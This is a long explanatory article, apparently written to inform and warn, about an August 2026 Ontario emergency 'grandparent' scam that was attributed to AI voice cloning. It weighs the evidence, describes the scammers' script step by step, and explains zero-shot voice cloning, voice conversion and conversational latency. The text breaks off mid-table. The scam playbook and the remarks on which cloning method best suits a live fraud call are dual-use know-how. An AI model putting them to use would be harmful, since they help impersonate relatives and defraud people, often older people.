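# The Ontario phone scam of August 2026 that was attributed to AI voice cloning

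## What happened to Angie McCaw

In the summer of 2026, Angie McCaw of Smiths Falls, in eastern Ontario, lost $12,250 to callers who falsely claimed that her brother had caused a car crash and needed money for bail. The Canadian television network CTV News reported the fraud on 6 August 2026, about a week after the first call. CP24, its sister news channel in Toronto, carried the written account, *‘It sounded like my brother’*. McCaw said that the first caller sounded like her brother. The reporter, Pat Foran, added that the scam "is believed to use AI voice cloning". As far as is known, nobody has published a recording or technical analysis of the call.

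The fraud took a well-known form, the emergency scam, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, or as someone acting for that relative, and asks for money at once. Many people call it the grandparent scam because the callers often pretend to be an older person's grandchild. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (2024) treats the grandparent scam as one of several variations, and also tracks emergency scams that arrive by text message or social media.

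CTV called the scam "new", which is wrong if it refers to the callers' story. The fraud is many years old, according to Windsor News Today's *OPP continue to get calls related to Grandparents Scam* (2026), which covers a warning that the Ontario Provincial Police (OPP) issued a month after McCaw's story aired. Police in Smiths Falls had already warned residents about it after a couple in their 60s lost $8,000, according to CTV News' *Smiths Falls, Ont. couple loses $8,000 in 'grandparent scam'*.

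The voice could be new. A voice clone is synthetic speech that software makes from a recording of a particular person to sound like that person. Harris (2023) warns in *AI voice and face cloning scams*, a page on an Ontario Securities Commission website for investors, that AI can imitate anyone's voice. But emergency scams go back decades, according to the personal finance site Money.ca. For most of that time callers could not get such software, so the supposed relative on the line must have been a human impostor, a caller who pretends to be the relative in his or her own voice. That method still works, so a familiar-sounding voice is not enough to show that a caller used AI.

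The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (CAFC) is the national police service that collects fraud reports from the public, gathers intelligence from them and helps local police with enforcement and prevention. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the Competition Bureau and the OPP manage it jointly. It dates from 1993 and does not conduct its own investigations, according to the Consumers Council of Canada's *Fraud or Suspected Fraud*. A victim who wants someone to look for the callers also has to go to the police.

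Figures from the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre (CAFC) give only a rough idea of losses to emergency scams. Its *Top 10 frauds in 2025* (2026) lists more than 112,000 fraud reports and $704 million in losses for the year. Emergency scams are not in the top ten by number of reports or by money lost. Prize fraud ranked tenth by money lost, at $5.7 million, so reported losses to emergency scams were presumably lower, if the CAFC counts them as a separate type. The CAFC estimates that victims report only 5% to 10% of fraud. Its *Fraud Trends* (2026) repeats that estimate and puts total fraud losses for the first half of 2026 at about $351 million. If emergency scams go unreported at the same rate, the real losses are ten to twenty times the reported ones.

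### The calls and the payments

McCaw told CTV that the call had come a week earlier, which puts it at about the end of July. "When I picked up the phone it sounded like someone I knew," she said. The caller then said he was Mike, which is her brother's name. McCaw is close to her brother and wanted to help as soon as she thought he was in trouble. She asked what was wrong, and the caller said he had been in an accident, had a broken nose, and was at fault because he had hit someone from behind.

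The details may have come from a stock script. Almost a year earlier, Goldenberg (2025) described in *The Suburban* a call to a woman in Hampstead, Quebec, whose supposed son had also been in a car accident and broken his nose. The same people may not have made both calls, since a script that works can easily pass between groups.

A second person then came on the line and claimed to be Mike's lawyer. This person said Mike needed money for bail or he would spend the night in jail. McCaw went to her bank and withdrew $6,000, and a courier came to her home to pick up the cash.

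The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre had publicly described nearly every element of this call three years earlier. Its *Emergency-grandparent scam* (2023) lists callers who claim to be a family member or a lawyer, a demand for immediate bail money, and a courier who comes for the cash. It also states that Canadian courts do not ask for cash to bail someone out, and that they require people to be present in court.

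Someone then contacted McCaw again and told her that Mike was being sued and that she needed to send money for his legal defence. She returned to the bank and withdrew another $6,250, this time from her line of credit, so she would ordinarily have to repay it with interest even if the cash was never recovered. A courier took that money as well.

| Payment | What the callers said it was for | Where the cash came from | Amount |
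|---|---|---|---|
| First | Bail | Bank withdrawal | $6,000 |
| Second | Legal defence in a lawsuit | Line of credit | $6,250 |
| Total | | | $12,250 |

McCaw discovered the scam by chance when she phoned her brother, Mike, after the second payment to see how he was doing and whether he was ready to stand trial. Nothing in her account suggests that she doubted the story when she called. He told her that there had been no accident, that he had no lawyer, and that someone had scammed her. "That is the first time when I realized this is not real," McCaw said. She felt relieved that Mike was not in trouble, and then angry. She said she was telling her story to warn others.

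### What McCaw witnessed and what the reporter inferred

McCaw knows most of the important facts first-hand. She heard a voice that sounded to her like her brother Mike's, heard a second person claim to be a lawyer, made two withdrawals, and handed over the cash. Mike himself told her that the callers' story was false. Her bank would have records of the withdrawals. There is no serious reason to doubt that the fraud took place, or that the man on the phone was someone other than Mike.

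McCaw also says the caller gave Mike's name himself. In some emergency scams the victim supplies the name without noticing, and Goldenberg reported that the woman in Hampstead thought she might have done so. If McCaw remembers the opening correctly, the callers probably knew something about her family before they dialled, although Mike is a common name and they could have guessed it. Knowing the name wouldn't show that they used voice cloning, because a human impostor could look it up just as easily.

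McCaw could not observe how the caller produced the voice. In the quotes CTV published, she does not mention AI and says only that the caller sounded like her brother. Either a voice clone or a good enough impostor would fit that description.

The AI claim comes from a sentence in the reporter's own narration about the kind of software that "the new scam" in general is thought to involve. The sentence does not attribute this belief to anyone, whether the police, McCaw or an expert who had looked into her case. The caption to the accompanying video states as fact that fraudsters are using AI to make a voice on the phone sound like a relative's, but it is also about fraud in general. A reader who combines the caption, the narration and McCaw's description could easily think someone had established that this call used AI, when that is only an inference, though a reasonable one in 2026.

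CTV quoted Jane Arnett, an expert at the cybersecurity company Check Point Software, who said that criminals need only 10 seconds of a person's voice to recreate it. How much speech the software needs, and how good the result is, depend on the system. According to the story, the quotation came from an interview "earlier this year", so Arnett was not commenting on McCaw's call.

Arnett very probably gave the interview about a different case. On 16 June, Foran (2026) reported in *Ontario man loses $6,000 after falling victim to an emergency scam* that a man named Neil said a caller had sounded exactly like his son. Money.ca then ran a piece on Neil's loss with an almost identical quotation from Arnett, which it credited to CTV News. If that is the same interview, Arnett gave it more than a month before McCaw got the call. The quotation supports the claim that criminals can clone a voice from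 a short sample, but it is not evidence that anyone cloned Mike's.

Later retellings have added nothing to this. Resemble AI, a company that sells voice AI, lists the case among other incidents as *Reported AI Voice Cloning Scam Costs Ontario Woman Over $12K*. The entry uses "reportedly" and "allegedly" where it should, but it relies entirely on CTV, so the entry and a news site's report of the case are not two independent sources.

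### What the CTV report leaves out

The story is a short consumer warning, and it does what such warnings are for. It was never meant to serve as a case file, and several things that would help to settle what happened are not in it:

- There is no mention of a recording. Most people do not record their calls, so this is unsurprising, but without one nobody can test the voice afterwards.
- There is no police finding, and no indication of whether McCaw reported the fraud to the police or to the CAFC.
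- There is no arrest, and no description of the courier. The story says that "a courier" came for the first sum and later that McCaw handed the full $12,250 to "the courier". That wording suggests one person, but the story never says outright that the same courier came both times.
- There is no word of a refund, or of any conversation with bank staff at either withdrawal.
- If the callers did clone Mike's voice, they needed a recording of him. The story does not identify one, or say whether any recordings of him were publicly available.

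It is unclear how long "Mike" spoke before the lawyer took over, and whether his voice came back when the callers asked for the second payment. A few words in a familiar voice would be much easier to fake than a long conversation, by either method. It is also unclear whether the two payments were made on the same day or several days apart.

The number that appeared on McCaw's phone is also unknown. Fraudsters can make a false number or name appear on the phone of the person they call, which is called caller ID spoofing. They can fake even a family member's number, according to the City of Winnipeg's *How fraudsters are using artificial intelligence* (2026). If McCaw's phone had shown Mike's number, that alone could have done much to convince her that the call was from him, an effect that CTV's narration attributes to the voice.

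CTV did not report whether McCaw's callers asked for secrecy, though it advised viewers to be cautious of callers who do. In the CAFC's description of the scam, the callers claim there is a gag order to stop the victim from speaking to anyone. It would be useful to know whether McCaw was told this, because a conversation with her brother finally exposed the fraud.

As of early December 2026, news searches for McCaw's name, and for police statements or arrests in Smiths Falls, turn up nothing further on the case, though they could have missed a brief item in the town's newspaper. In October the OPP issued a general fraud warning for eastern Ontario, covered in Napanee Today's *OPP warns Eastern Ontario residents about evolving fraud schemes* (2026). McGinnis's *Bowmanville man charged in Welland grandparent scam* (2026) reports that in November the Niagara police charged a Bowmanville man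 over a grandparent scam in Welland the month before. Welland is far from Smiths Falls, and there is no known link between that arrest and the people who called McCaw.

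## How the emergency story leads a relative to pay

The story McCaw heard follows nearly the same order from case to case. A supposed relative phones about an accident, a supposed lawyer or police officer takes over and asks for bail money, and someone comes to collect the cash. Later, the scammers call again with a reason to pay more. A 2026 police warning, covered in NetNewsLedger's *OPP warn Ontario residents about a fake bail scam using spoofed calls*, describes the same sequence.

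A familiar voice helps at the start, but some callers succeed without one. In 2021 a woman in Clearview Township, Ontario, lost $22,000 to a caller who posed as an officer of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and told her that her grandson was under arrest, according to The Creemore Echo (2021). The caller did not pretend to be the grandson. The story can evidently persuade people with little help from the voice, though the voice has had most of the attention in the 2026 case.

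### The opening and the name

Neil, the Ontario man whose loss CTV reported in June 2026, got his call on a Wednesday early that month. According to CP24's *‘It was his voice’*, the caller asked, "Do you know who this is?" Neil said it was Brian, his son, and the caller said that was right.

This opening takes almost no preparation. The caller needs a phone number and a voice that could belong to somebody's son, and the listener supplies the identity. If Neil had thought of a nephew, the caller could have posed as the nephew. The question probably also makes the listener less likely to doubt the answer, because he worked it out himself.

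A caller in Arizona tried the same trick on Joe Lewis, a Scottsdale police sergeant who works on financial crimes. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Scammer targets Arizona police sergeant in phone call*, Lewis answered with his rank and police department, but the caller still said "Grandpa?" and then "You do know who this is, right?" The caller presumably did not know whom he had reached. The trick is also known in Hong Kong, where an interview study, *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, treats "guess who I am" calls as a category of their own.

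McCaw remembers her call differently. She says the caller told her he was Mike before she used the name. Unless he guessed the name, which would usually fail immediately, he had to know that someone called Mike was close to whoever would answer that number. He did not have to know that Mike was her brother, since "it's Mike" would also work for a son or a nephew. In the quotes that CTV published, the caller never states how he is related to her.

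A caller who cloned Brian's voice would have had to pick out Brian, find a recording of him and match him to his father's phone number before dialling, so he would have had no need to ask Neil who was speaking. He might have asked anyway, to check that the copy was good enough or to get Neil to say the name. Still, the question fits better with a human impostor who did not yet know who he was pretending to be. CTV nevertheless states as fact, in the caption to its video about Neil, that AI cloned the son's voice. The opening of McCaw's call is compatible with either method, and the account of it depends on her memory, about a week after a frightening call, of who said the name first.

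Scammers can learn a relative's name before they call. According to the RCMP's *Fraudulent call for help from family members*, they often get everything they need from social media or from the victim. KDKA's *"Grandparent Scam" Targets Victims By Pretending Loved Ones Are Hurt* reports that a caller in Pittsburgh knew that a woman's grandson was named Michael and that he called her "Nanny". Her family could not explain how the caller knew, and the FBI's general view was that con artists find such details on Instagram, on Facebook and through Google searches. Some callers also break into the relative's email account, according to the City of Albuquerque's *Grandparent Scams*. *Grandchild in jail scam*, from AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes callers who could name the grandson's car, his girlfriend and his parents.

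Callers who know only some of a family's details can give themselves away. In the National Institute on Ageing's *How One Quick Call Saved a Retiree from a Costly “Grandparent Scam”*, a Canadian woman given the pseudonym Lina Ellsen asked, "Luke, is that you?", and the caller said yes. A supposed RCMP officer later referred to her nephew as Lucas, but his real name was Luca. Someone who had only the nickname she had supplied and guessed the rest would be likely to make that mistake. The wrong name made her suspicious enough to track down her nephew's number, and he answered from home.

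### The accident and the broken nose

An accident gives the listener something to worry about besides who is calling, and it sets up the later demands. McCaw's caller said he was at fault and had hit someone from behind, so the story includes a reason for an arrest and an injured or angry stranger who can sue. Neil's caller said he was facing charges for talking on his cellphone while driving. Other callers, including Ellsen's, leave out the crash and say that police found drugs in a friend's car. In this version the relative is blameless, and the supposed officer told Ellsen that he believed her nephew was innocent.

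The broken nose is an old excuse for a voice that sounds wrong. AP's *Police investigating telephone scam in Taunton* (2017) reports that an 80-year-old man in Massachusetts wired US$10,000 after a call claiming that his grandson had been in a car crash. The pretend grandson said his voice was different because he had broken his nose. That caller was almost certainly a human impostor. In May 2020, another caller told a grandmother that he sounded different because he had a "busted lip" that needed stitches, according to WPDH's *Watch Out For This Phone Scam that Targets Grandparents*. The City of Albuquerque lists crying and a broken nose as typical explanations for a changed voice.

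A claimed injury can keep the scam going even after the listener notices that the voice is wrong, because it explains the difference if the listener believes it. AP's *Imposter scams bilking consumers of millions* reports that Elfriede Flavin, an 80-year-old woman in Pennsylvania, noticed that the caller did not sound like her grandson. The supposed attorney then told her that her grandson had broken his nose, and she and her husband wired the money. An injury also gives the caller a reason to say very little. The Pittsburgh caller said he had broken his jaw as well and could hardly talk.

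McCaw thought her caller sounded like Mike, and CTV does not report that the caller blamed his voice on his nose. So the injury may have been an excuse that he did not need. It is weak evidence of how he produced the voice. An impostor would want such an excuse whether he used a poor voice clone or none, and a group working from an old script might have left the line in.

### The lawyer and the bail money

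In both the Neil and McCaw cases, the supposed relative was soon replaced on the phone by someone claiming to be his lawyer. Callers bring in another person to make the story more credible, according to police quoted in CP24's *OPP warn emergency grandparent scams on the rise in Niagara Falls region*. The hand-over probably also helps by taking the supposed relative off the line before the listener can ask him much, and replacing him with a stranger whose voice she has nothing to compare with.

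The fake official can also speak before the fake relative. In a 2023 case in Caledon, Ontario, a supposed police officer opened the call and a crying "nephew" joined afterwards, according to CTV News' *Officers will never attend a residence seeking bail money, OPP says*. The "officer" told the victim whom to expect before the "nephew" spoke.

The lawyer then names a sum and a deadline. Neil and McCaw each heard that the relative would spend the night in jail without bail, and each paid $6,000 at first, which is at the low end for Canadian cases. Callers asked an older couple for $7,000 in August 2023, according to the Saskatoon Police Service's *Public Advisory*. CTV News' *Norfolk resident defrauded of $9.1k by scammer possibly using AI technology* reports a demand for $9,150. Ellsen's callers wanted $9,000, and the woman in Clearview Township first paid $10,000. Callers may choose sums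 of this size because many people with savings can withdraw them in one visit to the bank.

Some callers also promise to return the money. Ellsen's caller told her she would get hers back on Tuesday, after the court dropped the charges, and Flavin heard something similar. This promise makes the payment look like a short loan to the court. CTV mentions no such promise to Neil or McCaw.

### How bail works in Ontario

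A real arrest in Ontario leads to a different process. Under the federal Criminal Code, a justice decides whether the accused can go free while waiting for trial. Most people released in Ontario leave custody on a promise to pay, according to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's *Presumption of Innocence Protected*. The accused, or a surety (a person who agrees to supervise the accused), pledges an amount of money and owes it only if the accused breaks a bail condition and a justice then orders payment.

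Cash bail exists in Canada, but as an exception. *Factum of the Applicants/Moving Parties* (Gourlay, DiGiuseppe and colleagues, 2026) lists the forms of release in the Criminal Code from the lightest, release with no money at stake, through a promise to pay and release with sureties, to the heaviest, a cash deposit. The prosecution must ordinarily show why every lighter form would be inadequate before a justice can impose a heavier one. Since 2019 the Code has also required justices to favour a promise to pay over a deposit if the accused or the surety has assets that could reasonably be recovered. Gourlay and his co-counsel wrote the factum for a lawsuit against Ontario, so it is advocacy, but this part follows the Code section by section.

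The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's advice that courts won't ask for cash is therefore a simplification, though a sensible one for a frightened person on the phone. It briefly became much less accurate in August 2026, when the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 278/26* (2026) required anyone who made a promise to pay in a release order to deposit the full amount in cash, or by money order or bank draft, within two business days of the accused's release. The regulation took effect on 17 August, after McCaw had paid. Two weeks later a judge suspended the deposit rules until he could decide whether they were constitutional (Chalmers (2026), in *Corporation of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association et al. v. Ontario*). The court does not appear to have issued a final decision by early December.

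The callers' story would also have been false under the new rules. The deposit is due after the accused has left custody, so paying it cannot get anyone released. A person who fails to pay faces a fine of up to $5,000. The deposit goes to a court clerk, who needs to see a completed form. If the court upholds the rules, it will be wrong to tell people that courts never ask for cash, but still correct to say that no court sends someone to their home to collect it.

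Few people have ever had to arrange bail, so most listeners can't check the supposed lawyer's claims against their own experience. Some of what they know about bail may come from American television. The Norfolk victim handed the money to someone claiming to be a bail bondsman, and police later pointed out that Canada has no bail bondsmen.

### Secrecy and the pickup

A conversation with the real relative would usually end the fraud, so callers have good reason to prevent one. Some use threats. In late 2025, callers in and around Regina told victims that they were under a gag order and would be punished if they told anyone about the money, according to the Saskatchewan RCMP's *Warning* (2025). Six confirmed victims lost more than $40,000 in total. Others appeal to affection. The caller posing as Ellsen's nephew said he was ashamed and knew he could trust her, and told her not to tell the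 family.

Secrecy can also keep a bank teller from hearing the real reason for a withdrawal. CBC's *Scammers can easily use voice-cloning AI to con family members* describes a 75-year-old woman it calls Jane. After her grandson's supposed lawyer told her about a gag order, she told her bank that she was buying her grandson a car for his graduation. She withdrew $7,150 and gave it to a man in plain clothes who came to her house posing as a bondsman.

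CTV mentions no demand for secrecy in either McCaw's case or Neil's. Perhaps its stories left one out, or perhaps the hurry was enough to keep them from checking. Neil phoned his son the next day and asked how the meeting with the lawyer had gone. Like McCaw, he seems to have called out of concern rather than to check the story. The couple in Saskatoon contacted their family before the pickup. In Pittsburgh, the grandson's mother happened to be visiting, and she texted him on another phone while the caller was still on the line.

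Neil's callers had an explanation for the home pickup, the strangest part of the story. The supposed lawyer said that the courts were backed up and that he could arrange for a rideshare driver to collect the package. An Uber driver came soon afterwards. This explanation makes the pickup sound like a favour to a worried father. The pickup also keeps the victim away from any courthouse, where a clerk could say that no such case existed. Callers do not always use a home pickup, though. Ellsen's callers wanted the cash delivered to a courthouse, and the Norfolk callers sent the victim to another address.

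### The second demand

A victim who has paid once has shown the callers that she believes them and can get cash. They then use the accident to justify asking for another payment. According to the OPP, the callers ring back to say that the other driver has died. Jane's callers said that the woman in the other car had miscarried and was suing.

| Victim | First payment | Reason given for the second demand | Second demand | Reported by |
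|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaw | $6,000 | Mike needed a defence against a lawsuit | $6,250 | CP24 |
| Jane | $7,150 | Lawsuit over a miscarriage | $20,000 | CBC |
| Clearview Township woman | $10,000 | More money needed for the grandson's release | $12,000 | The Creemore Echo |
| Flavin | US$10,000 | Crash victim had lost her baby, so bail had gone up | US$50,000 | AP |

In all four cases the callers asked for more the second time. Jane said she could only get $10,000, and she went back to the bank for it that morning. This time the callers wanted her to mail the cash, but she had an appointment and could not go out. The man who had promised to phone the following morning never did. Meanwhile, she heard on the radio about a scam in the area.

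Scammers may make more than two demands. York Regional Police's *Grandparent scams* describes an 81-year-old man in Newmarket, Ontario, and his wife, who made four payments between March and May 2022 and lost close to $100,000. Someone posing as an RCMP officer soon gained the couple's trust and persuaded them to keep paying for two months. A one-night deadline cannot explain payments over two months. The couple may have felt that each payment followed from the last, and that stopping would mean abandoning a grandson they had already paid to help.

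### Research on urgency, authority and emotion

Much of this account of how each step affects a listener is inferred from how the calls run. Researchers have tested some of the tactics, but mostly in settings very different from a phone call about a relative in jail.

*The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* (Lyu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) reports the closest test of urgency. Participants judged whether 16 short scenarios based on real situations were legitimate. Half the scenarios were fraudulent, and half offered a gain while the other half threatened a loss. Some participants were under time pressure and others were not. Time pressure made people more likely to fall for the frauds that threatened a loss, but had no significant effect on the frauds that offered a gain. The researchers' explanation is that people notice the obvious warning sign in an offer of easy money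 even when they are in a hurry, whereas a threatened loss takes longer to examine. The result fits emergency scams, which threaten a loss. But the participants were reading about online fraud, not hearing a frightened relative on the phone, so the effect in a real call could be larger or smaller.

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) tested how older adults respond to apparent authority by running a mock scam on 644 of them. Of these, 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of that group, or roughly one in eight of everyone tested, gave away personal information that could have put them at risk. Many of the people who were vulnerable had no cognitive impairment. The study did not measure how much the official title contributed to these responses, and it did not involve handing cash to a courier. *The psychology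 of the internet fraud victimization of older adults*, a 2022 systematic review, also names reliance on authority, such as official logos and names, as a reason why older people respond to fraud. A caller's claim to be a lawyer or an RCMP officer presumably has the same effect.

The findings on emotion give little support to the idea that only old people fall for such stories. *The Connection Between Deception Detection and Financial Exploitation*, a 2021 study, had younger and older adults judge emotional pleas, some of them from murderers who were lying. Older adults were more inclined to believe the pleas, and this inclination was associated with larger donations to the liars, yet the two age groups gave the liars similar amounts overall. *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud*, a 2025 review, cites earlier research in which strong emotion made both younger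 and older people more vulnerable to misleading advertisements, though an advertisement is very different from a call about an injured brother.

Studies of real victims get closer to the experience but usually depend on memory. *Mental States* (2022) drew on interviews with 17 people aged 18 to 25 who had lost money to online fraud. All of them had been deceived, so they could not be compared with people who heard the same story and hung up. The Hong Kong interviews included people who had not paid, but they too were recalling past calls, including one from 2016.

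Neil's and McCaw's accounts are both limited by hindsight. They spoke to CTV after learning the truth, when it is hard for anyone to separate what persuaded them during the call from what seems to explain it afterward. Both gave the voice as the main reason they were persuaded. They may be right, but the supposed lawyer did much of the talking about money, and neither could say what would have happened if the same story had come in a less familiar voice.

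## How software copies a voice from a short recording

Voice-cloning software needs little speech from the person it copies because its model has already been trained on thousands or even millions of hours of other people's speech. During training, the model learns how the same words sound in different voices, so a short sample is enough to steer it towards a new person's voice. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning because the model needs no further training on the new speaker.

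Microsoft's VALL-E showed in 2023 that a three-second sample could be enough to copy a voice. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system was trained on 60,000 hours of English from about 7,000 speakers, and describes this as hundreds of times more than existing systems used. *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on more than 2 million hours of speech, and *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes one trained on more than 5 million.

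### From a recording to new words

A text-to-speech system that clones voices takes a recording of a person and the text to say in that person's voice. It first turns the recording into numbers, commonly in one of two ways.

A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. A typical list has 192 entries, and its length doesn't depend on the length of the recording. The neural network that produces it is trained to give similar lists for recordings of the same person and different lists for recordings of different people. The words spoken should make little difference.

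The other way keeps more of the recording. An audio codec, software that compresses sound, cuts the recording into very short frames and replaces each frame with a few entries, called audio tokens, from fixed codebooks. VALL-E's codec produces 75 frames a second and eight tokens per frame, and each token has one of 1,024 values. Three seconds of speech therefore become 1,800 tokens.

Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from either a speaker embedding or a recording paired with its transcript. According to its technical report, the embedding allows cloning in real time, while the recording and transcript better preserve prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. This is probably because an embedding is a short summary of a voice, with little room for details such as how a person speeds up or trails off.

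Next, the model predicts what the new words would sound like in that voice. In a token-based system this closely resembles the way a chatbot predicts text. VALL-E looks for a likely set of tokens for the new speech, given the words and the sample:

p(C | x, R) = p(c₁ | x, r₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, R) × … × p(c₈ | c₁, …, c₇, x, R)

- p(A | B) is the probability of A given B.
- C is the full grid of tokens for the new speech, and c₁ to c₈ are its eight layers, one for each codebook.
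- x is the text, written as a sequence of speech sounds.
- R is the grid of tokens from the person's recording, and r₁ is its first layer.

The first layer matters most, because it carries broad properties such as the speaker's identity. The later layers add finer acoustic detail. VALL-E predicts the first layer one step at a time, so that each token depends on the ones before it:

p(c₁ | x, r₁) = ∏ₜ p(c₁(t) | c₁(1), …, c₁(t−1), x, r₁)

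Here t is the frame number, and ∏ multiplies the probabilities for all the frames together. The model draws each of these tokens at random according to the probabilities, so the same sentence comes out slightly differently each time. It then fills in the other seven layers one after another, predicting every frame of a layer at once. A decoder turns the finished grid back into sound.

Wang and colleagues also tested withholding the recording from the part of the model that predicts the first layer. The similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236, but the rate of word errors stayed at 5.9%. The voice therefore comes mostly from the recording, while the text supplies the words, so a clone can say things the person never said.

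Converting sound to tokens loses fine detail because it rounds the sound to the nearest codebook entry. VoxCPM2 avoids this by predicting unrounded numbers, in steps that each cover 160 milliseconds of sound. The overall sequence is the same, from recording to prediction to decoder.

### Measuring how close the copy is

To score a clone, researchers usually compute one speaker embedding for the clone and another for a real recording, and then measure the angle between them. For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

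cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top line, a · b, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The length of a, written ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose embeddings had only three entries, with a man's real voice giving (2, 1, 2) and a clone of it giving (2, 2, 1). Each has length 3, the square root of 4 + 4 + 1. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 9, gives a similarity of about 0.89. A stranger's voice at (−1, 2, 2) also has length 3, but the same calculation with the real voice gives (−2 + 2 + 4)/9, or about 0.44.

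A score of 0.89 is meaningful only when compared with the score the same network gives two genuine recordings of one person, which is often around 0.75. It would not mean that the clone fools 89% of listeners.

The other standard measure is the word error rate. Speech-recognition software transcribes the cloned speech, and researchers divide the number of wrong, missing and added words by the number of words in the original text.

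| Speech | Test | Word errors | Similarity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | LibriSpeech | 2.2% | 0.754 | Wang and colleagues |
| VALL-E (2023) | LibriSpeech | 5.9% | 0.580 | Wang and colleagues |
| Real recordings | Seed-TTS, English | 2.14% | 0.734 | *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) |
| VoxCPM2 (2026) | Seed-TTS, English | 1.84% | 0.753 | *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS (2026) | Seed-TTS, English | 1.54% | 0.762 | *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* |

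The two tests use different recordings, so VALL-E's figures can't be compared directly with the newer ones, but each system can be compared with the real speech in its own test. VALL-E scored much worse than real speech on both measures, whereas both 2026 systems score better than the real recordings.

Clones can score higher than real recordings on voice similarity, probably because two real recordings of a person differ in mood, room and microphone, while a clone copies some of these features from the sample that researchers compare it with. Wang and colleagues noticed that VALL-E copied a room's echo along with the voice. Synthetic speech also tends to be clear and regular, which makes it easier for speech-recognition software to transcribe.

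The score also depends on which network produces the embeddings. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, a rival system scores higher on English with one network, 0.786 to 0.762, but Qwen-Audio scores higher with another, 0.815 to 0.771. Some researchers therefore report scores from several networks. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) uses three.

*VALL-E 2* (2024) called its system the first of this kind to reach human parity. That claim is now unremarkable on these two measures, and recent gains are small. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) reports an average error rate of 2.51% over English, Chinese and a set of difficult sentences, against 2.95% for the best earlier system in its comparison. But the tests mostly use short sentences and strangers' voices, and they do not measure whether a sister would accept the copy as her brother's voice.

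### Voice conversion

Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One person talks, and the software changes the sound into another person's voice while keeping the words and timing. It still needs a sample of the target voice.

The software has to separate the words from the speaker's voice, then put the same words into a different voice. When the separation is incomplete, some of the original speaker's voice remains. *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) calls this timbre leakage and lists it, along with less natural speech, among the usual faults of live systems. *Conan* (Zhang, Tian and Duan, 2025) reports that these systems also have difficulty keeping the words intact at live speed and adapting to new speakers.

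Converting a voice live is harder than converting a finished recording, because the program has to start before the sentence is over and can't use the whole sentence to work out each sound. *X-VC* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) says it is difficult to match the target voice closely while keeping the delay short.

Voice conversion lets an impostor interrupt, hesitate or sob on cue, because the timing comes from a live human. But the caller has to act the part, and his choice of words and much of his manner of speaking stay his own.

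### Three ways to hold a conversation

A cloned voice is only useful on a phone call if it can respond to what the other person says. There are three basic ways to make this possible, and each fails in a different way.

| Method | Delay before a reply | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared clips | The time it takes to choose a clip | No clip fits an unexpected question |
| Typed replies | Typing time, plus roughly 0.1 to 0.3 seconds | Long silences, skipped words, the wrong emotion |
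| Live conversion | Roughly 0.1 to 0.2 seconds | The caller's own voice leaks through, or words blur |

The delays do not include any time added by the phone network. According to *An Ultra-Low Latency, End-to-End Streaming Speech Synthesis Architecture via Block-Wise Generation* (2026), it is widely accepted that people do not notice delays under 200 milliseconds in conversation.

Prepared clips are the simplest method, and the caller can catch any errors in them before the call. They work only as long as the listener says what the caller expects, which is fairly likely in an emergency scam. In CP24's account, the only question McCaw mentions asking "Mike" is what was wrong, which almost anyone would ask. A couple of clips could have covered everything she quotes him as saying before the supposed lawyer took over. An unexpected question, such as one about last weekend, would have been much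 harder to answer with a clip.

When a caller types the replies, most of the delay comes from typing. Qwen3-TTS produces its first sound after about 100 milliseconds when it serves one user, and after about 300 when it serves six at once. At 40 words a minute, an ordinary typing speed, a ten-word answer takes 15 seconds to write. A caller could fill some of that gap with stock phrases or groans, and slow answers might seem natural from an injured man.

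Software can also write the replies. *VocalNet-MDM* (2026) compares speech models that listen and compose their own answers, and finds delays of 0.37 to 1.37 seconds before the first sound. These models were not imitating a relative's voice, but the figures suggest that the time needed to type replies will not remain an obstacle.

Generated speech can still contain errors that a person would not make. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system for telephone assistants that skipped 21.9% of words when it treated the voice sample as the beginning of a speech to continue. Using the sample only as an example of the voice cut this to 1.7%. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026), which used call-centre recordings, found that a long passage can briefly switch to a different speaker's voice or become badly distorted. These long-passage faults would seldom affect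 a scam caller who says a few sentences and hands over the phone.

In live conversion, much of the delay comes from waiting for enough speech to convert. *MeanVC* (2025) describes a system that collects 160 milliseconds of sound and processes it in another 52, for a total of about 212. Guo and colleagues report 77 milliseconds from end to end. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a system that does not wait for later sounds, a step that usually adds 40 to 60 milliseconds. Its reported delay is below that range but excludes computing time. Human raters gave its similarity to the target voice an average score of 3.88. It runs about sixteen times faster than real time on a server processor, without a graphics card.

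So delay no longer rules out any of the three methods, although typed replies are still awkward when a person has to type them. Live conversion is the most flexible, and prepared clips are the least likely to produce an audible fault during the call.

### Is ten seconds of speech enough?

Ten seconds of speech is enough to make a recognisable copy of a voice, and some systems need only three. Arnett, the expert CTV quoted, overstated the likeness by saying that a copy made from 10 seconds would "sound exactly like the person".

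Several research groups have varied the length of the sample and measured the result.

| Source | Measure | Result by length of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Cosine similarity, 108 speakers | 3 s: 0.382; 5 s: 0.423; 10 s: 0.484 |
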